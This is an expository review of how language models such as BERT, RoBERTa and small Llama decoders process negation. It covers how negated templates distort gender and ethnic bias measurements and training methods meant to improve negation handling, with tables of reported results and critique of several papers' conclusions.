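A model could also produce a double negative because it doesn't register that "irrelevant" is negative. Evidence suggests that masked language models can at least learn to recognize such words as negative. Truong and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on four fifths of a word list and tested them on the rest, asking only whether each word contained a negation. BERT was right for 94.9% of the words and RoBERTa for 94.7%. The models' awkward way of splitting words did little harm to their accuracy.

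Those words stood alone, though, and a model can recognise a negative word without using it correctly in a sentence. Truong and colleagues also replaced words like "uninteresting" with "not interesting" in reviews, and note that the two don't always mean exactly the same thing. "Unhappy", for instance, is stronger than "not happy". Similarly, "not irrelevant" is often weaker than "relevant", so cancelling the two negatives and reading it as "relevant" can overstate the claim.

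Tan and Blanco (September 2026) tested negation inside words in longer texts. They built a collection of over 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia, covering 214 negative expressions. In one third of the examples, the negation is inside a word, such as "careless"; in another third, it is a separate word, such as "not" or "without"; and in the rest, it is a phrase, such as "no longer". They then trained existing models further to read one sentence and predict whether the next contains a negation.

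The tests covered BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and three small decoders (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5 billion). The main test was CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. Only the two encoders received further training on CondaQA itself before the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of negation in the extra training.

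| Model | No extra training | Inside a word | Separate word | Phrase | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8 | 50.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 48.6 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 58.9 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

Training on negation inside words helped all four models most, but the gain was large only for RoBERTa-large. CondaQA also groups related versions of a question. RoBERTa-large answered every question correctly in 12.7% of groups without the extra training and in 33.4% with it.

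Without the extra training, RoBERTa-large got 51.3% right when the negation was inside a word and 57.2% when it was a separate word. BERT-large got 47.0% and 46.9%. Compared with the 95% accuracy on isolated words, these figures suggest that the difficulty is mostly in using a negation to understand a passage, not in noticing it.

Tan and Blanco attribute the improvement to learning about negation, not to extra training in general. To check this, they gave the models the same amount of training on affirmative sentences, using BERT's original sentence-pair task, and report that it made the models worse. On CondaQA, that is true of BERT-large and both Llama models, but RoBERTa-large rose from 54.1% to 63.9%. Extra training of any kind could therefore account for about 10 points of its 14-point improvement, leaving about 4 that depend on the negations.

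The advantage of training on negation inside words may also come partly from variety, since the training examples contained 167 different words of this kind, against 36 separate negation words and 11 phrases. When Tan and Blanco limited each type to its six most common expressions, with equal numbers of examples, RoBERTa-large scored 66.4% after training on negation inside words and 66.1% after training on separate words. BERT-large still scored higher after training on negation inside words, at 47.9% against 44.3%, though 44.3% is lower than its score without extra training.

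## Bias tests run with and without "not"

To find out whether "not" affects a bias probe, a researcher has to run the probe with and without the word and compare the results. Touileb did this in 2022 for eight models, four English and four Norwegian.

### Pronouns for 353 occupations

The occupations come from Norway's official statistics. Touileb kept the 353 in which the shares of women and men differ by more than 15%, and translated them for the English models. The list is detailed, with doctor and general practitioner as separate occupations. Touileb put each occupation into four sentences with a blank for the pronoun ("works as", "worked as", "will work as" and "is going to work as") and into the negated version of each, then recorded which pronoun the model gave a higher probability, "he" or "she" in English and "han" or "hun" in Norwegian.

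The table shows the percentage of occupations for which the preferred English pronoun changed when "not" went in.

| Sentence | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works as / does not work as | 6.62% | 14.12% | 17.29% | 15.27% |
| worked as / did not work as | 3.74% | 2.30% | 10.66% | 12.96% |
| will work as / will not work as | 8.93% | 13.25% | 7.78% | 8.93% |
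| is going to work as / is not going to work as | 5.76% | 11.81% | 10.95% | 31.41% |

These percentages fit a list of 347 occupations better than one of 353 (17.29% is 60 out of 347, for example), perhaps because a few Norwegian job titles have the same English translation. Assuming 347 occupations, the pronoun changed in 631 of 5,552 comparisons (11.4%), and 598 of those changes were from "she" to "he". Most of the exceptions come from RoBERTa-large, where about a quarter of the changes in the present tense and with "will" were to "she".

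Touileb concludes that negation has little effect, citing a shift in fewer than 16% of occupations in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and sentence. The appendix tables show 21 such combinations, 14 English and 7 Norwegian. The count reaches 24 only if the cut-off is raised to about 21%.

The tables are probably right and the text wrong, because the tables agree with each other. For example, we can work out how many occupations RoBERTa-large pairs with "she" in "is not going to work as" by starting from "is going to work as" and adding the negation, or by starting from "does not work as" and changing the tense. Both methods give 115 fewer occupations than in "works as".

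The conclusion also suits the English models better than the Norwegian ones, all of which use BERT's design.

| Sentence | NorBERT | NorBERT2 | NB-BERT | NB-BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20.39% | 57.50% | 25.49% | 9.63% |
| Past | 23.51% | 39.37% | 18.41% | 11.61% |
| Future with "skal" | 13.88% | 41.64% | 30.02% | 14.44% |
| Future with "kommer til å" | 7.64% | 13.88% | 24.36% | 9.91% |

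The average here is 22.6%, twice the English figure. In the present tense, NorBERT2 changed its pronoun for 203 of the 353 occupations, which is not a small effect, and every change was from "hun" to "han". Almost all the changes in NorBERT and NB-BERT went the other way, including all 90 of NB-BERT's present-tense changes, which were to "hun". So the direction depends on the model, even among models of the same language.

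### Why a drift towards "he" doesn't show understanding

A one-way drift can look like a correct response to "not". In the nurse calculation, a model that handles negation well should return each uncommon job to its usual balance between "he" and "she". If that balance favours "he", the jobs that went with "she" will switch to "he", and none will switch the other way.

But a model can produce the same drift without connecting "not" to the job, if "does not work as" makes "he" slightly more probable whatever the job is. The invented odds below compare the two cases.

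| Occupation | "works as" | "does not work as": wording favours "he" | "does not work as": model discounts the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | she, 8 to 1 | she, 5.3 to 1 | he, 2 to 1 |
| Cashier | she, 1.2 to 1 | he, 1.25 to 1 | he, 2 to 1 |
| Driver | he, 3 to 1 | he, 4.5 to 1 | he, 2 to 1 |
| Engineer | he, 6 to 1 | he, 9 to 1 | he, 2 to 1 |

In the third column, the negated wording multiplies the odds of "he" by 1.5 in every row. This changes one job's preferred pronoun from "she" to "he", but the ratio between the nurse's odds and the engineer's stays the same. In the last column, all four jobs end up with the same odds. The engineer's odds of "he" fall from 6:1 to 2:1, but a count of preferred pronouns doesn't show this because "he" still comes first. Touileb counted only the preferred pronoun, so we can't tell the two cases apart directly from the results.

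The results for tense are useful, however, because Touileb also compared the affirmed sentences with each other, and changing "works as" to "worked as" does not negate the sentence.

| Model | Pronouns changed by "worked" | Of these, to "he" | Pronouns changed by "does not work" | Of these, to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29 | 29 | 23 | 22 |
| BERT-large | 59 | 59 | 49 | 46 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33 | 31 | 60 | 60 |
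| RoBERTa-large | 25 | 23 | 53 | 39 |

For both sizes of BERT, the past tense moved more occupations to "he" than "not" did. For RoBERTa, "not" had about twice the effect of the past tense. Across all the English models, replacing the present tense with another tense changed 8.6% of pronouns on average, while adding "not" changed 11.4%. In these English probes, an ordinary rewording therefore changed about three-quarters as many pronouns as "not" did.

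Touileb suggests that the tense effect may arise because past-tense text reflects the jobs people used to hold, while text about the future may mention women more often in jobs that were once closed to them. That could explain why "worked as" favours "he", but not why "does not work as" also favours "he" for both nurses and engineers.

RoBERTa-large's 31.41% seems to depend on one wording. Changing "does not work as" to "is not going to work as" moved 94 occupations, 92 of them to "he", although both sentences contain "not". Changing "works as" to "is going to work as" moved only 36, 15 of them to "she". Something about "is not going to work as" makes "he" much more probable for this model, so a researcher who tried only that sentence would have overestimated the model's response to negation.

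NorBERT2's results are the hardest to interpret. The past tense alone changed its preferred pronoun for 119 occupations, nearly all to "han", so part of the shift doesn't depend on negation. Adding "not" changed many more. The tables also imply that NorBERT2 preferred "hun" for at least 252 of the 353 occupations in the plain present tense, so many could switch to "han". If it generally prefers "han" in negated sentences, it may be responding correctly. Dividing by the prior, as Kurita and colleagues do, would settle this, but Touileb's study doesn't do so.

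### "Men" in both templates

BehnamGhader and Milios compared the original English BERT with GreekBERT and ParsBERT, which share its design but were trained on Greek and Persian. They filled the blank in a prompt with each group word, computed the pseudo-likelihood of the finished sentence, and rescaled the results to add up to one. For "It's better for scientists to be [MASK]", "men" scored 0.751 in English, 0.954 in Greek and 0.603 in Persian.

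With occupations in a gendered template, "men" was more probable both with and without a negation. BehnamGhader and Milios say the probabilities should have inverted "at least to some extent" for the answers to be consistent. They explain that the models reacted to the occupation and disregarded the "not", though the English model seemed to handle negation somewhat better than the other two.

The expectation that "not" will reverse the gender balance is usually wrong for a sentence about facts, such as who is or isn't a nurse, because the correct answer is close to the usual balance of men and women. It is more reasonable for "shouldn't", because someone who thinks scientists should be men is unlikely to write that men shouldn't be scientists. If everyone who wrote about the question preferred either men or women, the shares of men in the "should" and "shouldn't" sentences would add up to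 100%, and a full reversal would be correct. But most people who write about scientists have no such preference, and "men shouldn't be" often continues with something other than a job. So it is fair to expect some shift towards "women" for male-dominated jobs, but not to specify how much.

Their published bias scores can't show whether any such movement took place. The categorical bias score takes the logarithm of each group word's sentence probability, computes the variance across the group words, and averages over templates and concept words. For two group words whose log probabilities differ by *d*, the variance is

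$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{d^2}{4}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a model that favours "men" by 2 to 1 gets the same score as one that favours "women" by 2 to 1. A perfect reversal would therefore leave the score unchanged.

| Template | English | Greek | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's better for [job] to be [MASK] | 1.45 | 2.16 | 0.29 |
| [MASK] are [job or trait] | 0.47 | 15.21 | 0.38 |
| [MASK] shouldn't be [job or trait] | 0.13 | 1.45 | 0.89 |

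If there are two group words, the score for "shouldn't be" corresponds to a typical ratio between them of about 2 to 1 in English, 11 to 1 in Greek and 6.6 to 1 in Persian. English BERT is therefore fairly close to balance in the negated template, which gives some support to the remark that it did better than the others. But its score for "[MASK] are" was also small, and "shouldn't be" is not the negation of "are". The Persian score is higher for "shouldn't be" than for either affirmed template, but the variance doesn't show whether "men" or "women" gained.

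BehnamGhader and Milios combine all the gender templates into one score per model, which is 0.63 for English, 6.46 for Greek and 0.48 for Persian. Without the "shouldn't be" template, a simple average of the Persian templates would be about 0.32, so that template accounts for a good part of the Persian model's measured bias. It is unclear whether that part reflects bias or a failure to process "shouldn't".

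### Negated verbs in an inference test

Researchers also measure bias through natural language inference. The *BiasNLI* benchmark has around two million sentence pairs about gender and occupations, such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, so the correct answer is always "neutral". A model that answers otherwise may be assuming something about the doctor's gender. The score is the percentage of neutral answers, and a higher percentage means less bias.

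In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) negated the verb in both sentences, giving "The doctor did not buy a bagel" and "The man did not buy a bagel". The correct answer is still "neutral". In a separate version, they inserted an irrelevant clause such as "who came in the afternoon". All five models had further training on inference, and four started out as masked language models.

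| Model | Original | Irrelevant clause | Negated verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 44.81% | 60.85% | 45.76% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.32% | 60.84% | 62.63% |
| RoBERTa-base | 15.25% | 30.26% | 20.04% |
| RoBERTa-large | 16.81% | 15.69% | 10.45% |
| ELMo-based model | 41.64% | 40.43% | 13.40% |

Negation made three models look less biased and two look more biased. The ELMo-based model changed the most, with neutral answers falling from 41.64% to 13.40%. By Selvam and colleagues' own definition, fewer neutral answers mean more bias, but they describe this change as a drastic reduction in bias. The same error affects their description of the model's change in rank, which went from less biased than RoBERTa-base to more biased.

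Neither reading has much to do with gender. A doctor who "did not buy" something is no more or less likely to be a man, so a model that had learned a stereotype about doctors should show it equally in both versions. It seems more likely that negation pushed some models towards a different answer for every pair, regardless of occupation. The irrelevant clause had a similar effect. It moved ALBERT by 16 points, while the negated verb moved it by one.

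### How much rewording alone changes a bias score

A change after adding "not" is informative only if it is larger than the changes caused by harmless rewording, which can be very large. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) applied Kurita and colleagues' log probability score to RoBERTa-base and counted how many character traits it associated more with male words than with female ones. They started from "[MASK] is [trait]" and wrote four other versions with roughly the same meaning, none of which contains a negation.

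| Sentence | Positive traits associated with men | Negative traits associated with men |
|---|---|---|
| [MASK] is … | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [MASK] was … | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [MASK] can be described as … | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| Average of all four rewordings | 52.50% | 55.27% |

If the last row is a plain average, the other two sentences, "tends to be" and "is prone to being", must average about 69% for positive traits and 74% for negative ones.

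A researcher could use these results to argue either that RoBERTa-base associates nearly all traits with women or that it associates most of them with men. In each row, the figures for positive and negative traits are within five points of each other, although the traits have opposite meanings. The outcome depends mostly on the wording of the sentence and little on the trait. This resembles the drift in Touileb's results, where a change of tense moved many occupations to the same pronoun. Here it happened even though the score divides by a prior.

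If adding "not" to "[MASK] is [trait]" raised the percentage from 22% to 50%, that would not be enough to show a strong response to negation, because changing "is" to "was" raised it even more, to 67%.

Seshadri and colleagues saw similar instability in other tasks. On BiasNLI, putting the sentences into the passive changed the difference between female and male words in the share of neutral answers from −0.114 to 0.175, which reversed the apparent direction of the bias. In a sentiment test, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias than the original template did.

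Sentence scores are no steadier. In *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022) took the first 100 pairs of CrowS-Pairs and reworded the stereotype, for example replacing "bad at saving money" with "bad at pinching pennies", but left the group words unchanged. For each of the resulting 383 pairs, they checked whether the model still gave the higher score to the same sentence.

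| Model | Agreement, all types of bias | Agreement, gender |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 75% | 71% |
| BERT-base | | 67% |
| RoBERTa-large | | 43% |
| MPNet-base | 57% | 43% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | | 38% |

MPNet is a 2020 encoder trained partly to predict hidden words. The paper doesn't make clear whether each reworded pair counts separately or whether all the versions of an original have to agree. If each counts separately, random guessing would give 50%, and ALBERT's 38% for gender would be worse than chance. If all must agree, chance would be far lower and the models would look better. In either case, swapping in synonyms often changes the result.

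Most of the score differences are small, between −0.25 and 0.25, so replacing a verb with a near-synonym can reverse them. One pair describes a girl whom either a "black" man or a "white" man had attacked. ALBERT's score for "black" was higher by 0.0177 with "attacked" and by 0.0609 with "assaulted", but with "ambushed" the score for "white" was higher by 0.1344. The table of these results probably contains an error, because the rows for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large are identical except for one digit in the fourth decimal place, but the ALBERT example doesn't depend on those rows.

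Adding "not" changes a sentence more than swapping in a synonym does, because it adds a word, alters the verb form and shifts every prediction around it. If replacing "attacked" with "ambushed" is enough to reverse which option the model scores higher, a reversal after adding "not" to a single pair is weak evidence that the model understood the negation.

The way a group is named also affects the bias score. BehnamGhader and Milios tested more than 100 ethnic groups. In English, the score was 12.14 with names like "Americans" and 5.57 with "people from" a place. In Greek, the same change lowered the score from 165.82 to 52.13.

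### Stereotypes that contain a negation

In the tests described so far, researchers added the negation. Some stereotypes already contain one, such as "Women can't drive", and benchmarks written by crowdworkers include sentences like this. If a model ignores "not", these sentences reverse the meaning of its score.

Suppose a model associates driving with men, and CrowS-Pairs compares "Women can't drive" with "Men can't drive". When the procedure hides "drive", the model gives it a probability of, say, 0.05 after "Men can't" and 0.03 after "Women can't", much as it would after "can". If "can't" has the same probability in both sentences, "Men can't drive" gets the higher score. The test then counts the model as going against the stereotype, even though the only association involved, between men and driving, is the stereotype.

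This can pull a model's overall score towards the ideal of 50%. If a model chose the stereotype in 80% of ordinary pairs but, because it ignores "not", in only 20% of the pairs in which the stereotype depends on a negation, and such pairs made up a tenth of the benchmark, its score would be

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$$

The model would look less biased than it is because it handles negation badly. A model with the same associations but better language understanding could score higher, and so look more biased.

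Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four bias benchmarks in 2021. According to Seshadri and colleagues, they found unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies, and datasets that don't make clear what they measure or which behaviour they test. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya cite the same work as a reason to doubt how well scores like those from CrowS-Pairs capture bias. Negated sentences are one example of the problem. A low score on "Women can't drive" could mean that the model lacks the stereotype, or that it has the stereotype but doesn't respond to "can't". The benchmark gives the same score in both cases.

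Negation also appears in templates that weren't designed to test it. One of BehnamGhader and Milios's templates for religious bias is "I don't like [MASK] because they are always so [trait]". Its score is 33.42 in Persian, against 7.55 for the plain "[MASK] are [trait]". The larger score could come from the hostility in "don't like", from "because" or "always", or from the length of the sentence. Running "I like [MASK] because they are always so [trait]" would show whether "don't" contributed. If it didn't, the template is measuring which religions the model links to the trait, as the plain template does.

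### Taking a negated completion for the model's opinion

Suppose a model completes "[MASK] should be engineers" with "men" at a probability of 0.70 and "women" at 0.30, and completes "[MASK] shouldn't be engineers" with "men" at 0.68 and "women" at 0.32. The preferred completions contradict each other, so at most one could be the model's opinion, and the scores don't show which. The negated result alone therefore doesn't show that the model disapproves of male engineers. "Shouldn't" can account for only the 0.02 difference between the prompts, and an ordinary rewording can cause much larger changes.

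This mistake can make a model look better or worse than it is. If a model fills in "[MASK] shouldn't be nurses" with "women", the answer may look like a rejection of a stereotype, and the same answer to "[MASK] shouldn't be housewives" even more so, when the model has only repeated its usual pairings. Readers are more likely to notice surprising results, so striking examples from negated prompts are a poor sample of what a model does.

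Even without a negation, a completion doesn't show who did what. BehnamGhader and Milios found that English and Greek BERT linked Ukrainians with adjectives about violence, and suspect that the cause was news coverage of the fighting in Ukraine. They point out that this link doesn't distinguish victims from perpetrators. A "not" in the template is supposed to specify whether a claim is affirmed or denied, so if the model ignores it, the completion shows only an association.

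Recent decoders still have a related problem. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) paired stereotypes with their opposites, such as "good at math" and "bad at math". Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave "are good at math" an average log probability per word piece of −2.82 after "Girls" and −3.15 after "Boys", which seems to favour girls. But it gave "are bad at math" −2.78 after "Girls" and −3.26 after "Boys", which seems biased against them. Across the models and four languages tested, such contradictions occurred in 17–30% of the stereotypes. They come mostly from the group words rather than from a failure to process "not", because Stepanova and colleagues knew that language models handle negation badly and avoided "not" in the opposites wherever possible. Scores that compare four sentences at once can cancel this general preference for one group.

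### Taking an unchanged score for confirmation of the bias

The other mistake is to treat getting the same answer with and without "not" as extra evidence of a stereotype. If "he" comes first in both "[MASK] is an engineer" and "[MASK] is not an engineer", a researcher may conclude that the stereotype is too strong for a denial to remove, or count the negated template as a second test that agrees with the first.

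Neither conclusion follows for a model that barely responds to "not", because the negated template is nearly the same test again. Touileb's English models kept their pronoun in 88.6% of comparisons. Suppose one model prefers "he" for engineers because of a stereotype, another prefers it because "he" often begins a sentence of this shape, and each keeps its pronoun 88.6% of the time when "not" appears. An unchanged pronoun is then equally likely from both models, so it provides no evidence about which explanation is right. For the same reason, the eight versions of each of Touileb's probes can't count as eight independent confirmations.

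Selvam and colleagues argue that in bias benchmarks, treating a change in a model's answer as evidence of bias assumes that the model understands language almost perfectly. Otherwise, its mistakes about language count as bias too. Interpreting an unchanged answer requires the same assumption. If a model understood "not", an unchanged "he" would be informative but not conclusive, since "he" may rightly remain the top answer if it is far more common to begin with.

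An unchanged score after adding "not" is evidence about how the model handles negation. It suggests that the bias result from the affirmed template has to be judged on its own. A stereotype found with that template may well be real, even if adding "not" doesn't change the completion.

The same caution applies when a score improves. If adding "not" moves a model towards an even split between "he" and "she", the cause may be the negation, the new verb form or a general drift towards one pronoun. NorBERT2 began with a large majority of "hun" ("she") and moved only towards "han" ("he"), so such a drift would make it look more balanced even if its predictions did not reflect the meaning of the negation.

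## What retraining and internal analysis show about the cause

A negated bias prompt misleads when the model barely responds to "not". The cause could be the architecture, if a network of BERT's design cannot represent how "not" changes a sentence. It could be the objective, if predicting hidden words does too little to teach this. Or it could be the data, if ordinary text has too few passages in which "not" determines the right word. Researchers have tested these explanations by training BERT on different text or with a different objective, and by examining its internal states.

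### An artificial language with as many negated as affirmed sentences

Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base network from scratch on an invented corpus with equal numbers of affirmed and negated sentences. The corpus had 200 subjects in ten groups of 20, and each group had fixed properties drawn from ten pairs of opposite adjectives. If a group was "good", then "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true for every member x.

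For 70% of the subjects, the training text included all the true sentences, both affirmed and negated. For the other 30%, it included only the affirmed or only the negated sentences, and the missing ones were used as the test. A network that had learned how "not" works with opposites could complete "x is not [MASK]" with "bad" after seeing only "x is good".

| Training | Seen sentences, affirmed | Seen sentences, negated | New sentences, affirmed | New sentences, negated |
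|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Further training to label sentences true or false | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The network memorised most of its training sentences but got only about a fifth of the new ones right. The test score levelled off as training went on, so Kassner and Schütze rule out overfitting. They suspect that language models handle negation badly because negated sentences are much rarer than affirmative ones in ordinary text. That can't be the full explanation, because the two were equally common in their experiment and the network still failed.

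The network scored just as low on new affirmed sentences, so the failure wasn't specific to "not". It was no better at getting from "x is not bad" to "x is good" than at going the other way. It seems to have stored each sentence separately without learning the rule that connects them.

The second row of the table is evidence that the architecture is not the cause, since the same network reached 100% after training on labelled examples. But labelling is easier than predicting a missing word, because the classifier is given the finished sentence and only has to choose between two labels. Every false sentence was also a true one with "not" added or removed.

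Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, found a similar result in ordinary English. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but with "not" in both sentences the implication runs the other way. They built 2,678 sentence pairs of this kind, 1,202 of them with "not". After training on SNLI, a large inference data set, BERT-base correctly labeled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. Random guessing would score 50%, so BERT-base must have treated nearly every negated pair as if the "not" were missing.

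Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI to the training data, with about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results, perhaps because few of them require this kind of reasoning. Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT-base further on some of their negated pairs and tested it on pairs that swapped different words. It scored 90.0% on the new pairs, and its accuracy on SNLI fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%.

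A model with BERT's architecture can learn from about a thousand suitable examples that "not" reverses an inference. However, this experiment measured inference, not how the model fills in blanks.

### BERTNOT: penalising the wrong word

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to repair blank-filling directly. They trained BERT-base further on 20,000 examples for each of two objectives and called the result BERTNOT. A training example for negation takes four steps:

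1. A program takes a Wikipedia sentence of up to 20 words, analyses its grammar and negates it by fixed rules. "Humans have a rational soul" becomes "Humans do not have a rational soul". A native speaker judged 94 of 100 sampled negations correct.
2. The program hides one word of the negated sentence, usually the object. Here it is "soul".
3. It puts the original sentence in front as a reference, so the model reads "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational [MASK]."
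4. Training lowers the probability of "soul" at the blank.

The original sentence is included as a reference because a negated Wikipedia sentence isn't necessarily false. "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" could be true of many people, so "improvements" isn't a wrong prediction on its own. When the original sentence comes first, repeating "improvements" in the negated sentence contradicts it.

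The penalty in the last step is the unlikelihood loss:

$$L_{UL}(x_u) = -\log\big(1 - p(x_u \mid x_{1:T})\big)$$

Here *x*<sub>u</sub> is the word to avoid and *x*<sub>1:T</sub> is the whole input. If the model gives "soul" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.05 it is 0.05. The loss rises with the word's probability, the reverse of ordinary training.

Using this loss alone could damage the model's other predictions, so Hosseini and colleagues added a second one. When the second sentence is an exact copy of the first, with no negation, the model should predict what it predicted before the extra training:

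$$L_{KL} = D_{KL}(p_{LM} \,\|\, p)$$

This measures how far the new probabilities *p* have moved from the original ones, *p*<sub>LM</sub>, and is zero if nothing has changed. They also applied it to ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

BERTNOT was tested on the negated factual questions of Kassner and Schütze, which were not part of its training. The error rate is the percentage of negated questions for which the model's top completion is still the correct answer to the affirmed version.

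| Source of the questions | BERT-base | Second loss only | BERTNOT without reference sentences | BERTNOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.61 | 4.97 | 5.96 | 2.10 |
| ConceptNet | 2.24 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Wikidata | 21.42 | 21.77 | 21.54 | 11.86 |
| Places and dates of birth and death | 3.76 | 3.99 | 3.73 | 1.10 |
| Average | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 |

The average error fell from 9% to 4%, and accuracy on the affirmed questions stayed about the same. But this average gives each source equal weight, and Wikidata supplies 79% of the questions. When weighted by the number of questions, the error fell from roughly 18% to 10%.

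As in the earlier factual tests, a low error rate on negated questions may only mean that the model doesn't know the answers, so it helps to compare that rate with accuracy on the affirmed questions. BERT-base answered 29.1% of the affirmed Wikidata questions correctly and wrongly gave the affirmed answer to 21.4% of the negated ones, about three-quarters as often. For BERTNOT the proportion was about two-fifths, which is an improvement but still leaves many errors.

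The middle columns show that, without the reference sentences, BERTNOT did no better than a version with no negation training. Penalising a word after "not" helped only when the text showed that the word was wrong. This supports the idea that ordinary text gives a weak signal about negation, since few of its negated sentences come with a statement that rules out a particular word.

The repair didn't carry over to BERT-large. With the same training settings, apart from a smaller batch size, its error rate rose slightly on all four sources. A learning rate ten times higher lowered the errors, but accuracy on the affirmed SQuAD questions fell from 16.8% to 11.6%. Hosseini and colleagues say the method needs further tuning for the larger model.

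Another weakness of the unlikelihood loss is that it identifies a wrong word without indicating a good one. Before the extra training, BERT-base gave "Apple" a probability of about 0.17 in both "iOS is developed by [MASK]" and its negation. BERTNOT lowered "Apple" to 0.05 in the negated sentence and put "Microsoft" first, as a person might. But its top completions for "Charles Nodier did not die in [MASK]" were "vain", "error" and "doubt", which make natural phrases but don't name a place.

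Training with an unlikelihood loss can cause serious problems in larger models. When Yoon and colleagues used it on the decoder Gemma 3 12B, the model changed its answer to nearly every negated question in their main test set. But the share of changed answers that were still of the right type, such as a city for a question about a capital, fell from 99.7% to 54.0%.

### Predicting whether the next sentence is negated

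To teach BERT and RoBERTa from passages in which a negation decides whether the text makes sense, Rezaei and Blanco used two tasks that need no human labels. In next sentence polarity prediction, the model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. The other task modifies BERT's original sentence-pair task, in which the model decides whether the second sentence really follows the first. The wrong candidates are now the true next sentence with a negation added or removed, instead of random sentences.

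Rezaei and Blanco's data set has about 6.4 million pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences, half with a negated second sentence. They altered sentences using fixed rules for "not", "n't" and "never", and 96 of 100 sampled alterations were correct. They had also tried GPT-4 and Llama 2 for this step, but both kept rewriting the sentences to preserve their meaning. Most models stopped improving after training on a million pairs.

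The experiments covered the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on nine benchmarks. Two of these are fill-in-the-blank tests, one with the original factual questions and the other with their negated versions. The table shows results on the Wikidata questions, where the extra training was the sentence-pair task.

| Model | Error on negated questions, before | After | Accuracy on affirmed questions, before | After |
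|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 22.31 | 2.35 | 29.48 | 28.78 |
| BERT-large | 24.88 | 5.71 | 30.02 | 29.00 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.36 | 0.31 | 11.93 | 11.28 |
| RoBERTa-large | 14.32 | 0.38 | 15.48 | 15.46 |

The errors nearly disappear, including in the large models. The results look far better than BERTNOT's, but Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could reach an error rate of zero by behaving randomly whenever the input contains a negation. Accuracy on affirmed questions stayed steady, which shows that the training didn't damage blank-filling in general, but not that the new completions after "not" were sensible. The training included no practice at filling blanks, so it didn't reward good replacements.

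Training on both tasks at once caused general damage to the two RoBERTa models. Accuracy on the affirmed Wikidata questions fell from 11.9% to 6.8% for RoBERTa-base and from 15.5% to 3.7% for RoBERTa-large. Their error rates on the negated versions were very low, at 0.21% and 0.78%, partly because the models could no longer give some of the answers even when the questions were affirmed.

The other seven benchmarks are downstream tasks, in which the model is trained further and then answers questions or classifies text. The main one is CondaQA, the set of questions about passages with negations that Tan and Blanco later used. The gains below also come from the sentence-pair task. "Consistent" is the percentage of question groups in which the model answered every version correctly.

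| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA consistent | Negated RTE pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 → 47.8 | 3.4 → 3.6 | 52.7 → 74.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 → 51.9 | 3.6 → 11.1 | 53.4 → 78.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 → 57.3 | 2.4 → 17.6 | 58.7 → 78.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 → 68.0 | 29.6 → 34.0 | 84.7 → 87.2 |

All four accuracy gains on CondaQA are statistically significant, but the size of RoBERTa-large's gain is harder to judge. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 points from a starting point that differs by more than three times that amount from the 54.1% earlier work had measured for the same model without extra training.

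On negated pairs from SNLI and MNLI, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +2.7 points. BERTNOT showed the same pattern, gaining 9 points on negated RTE pairs and less than 2 on the other two. RTE has far less training data than SNLI or MNLI, and Hosseini and colleagues suspect that long training on the larger datasets makes a model forget what it learned about negation.

Not all the gains can come from better handling of negation. RoBERTa-large's score on WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 0.69 to 0.77, although none of the negations in that test affects the answer. Extra training on whether two sentences fit together probably helps with other things too.

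### Sentence representations

Encoders are now often used to represent a whole sentence as a list of numbers, so that a search engine can compare texts by how close their lists are. Negation causes trouble in this use too. MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained MPNet to separate such sentences. For each of about 31,000 sentences, GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions, including some with the negation inside a word, and two hedged versions, such as one with "reportedly". Training pulled each sentence's representation towards the hedged versions and away from the negated ones. The similarity to "Global warming is a hoax" fell to 0.39, and the similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose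 to 0.85.

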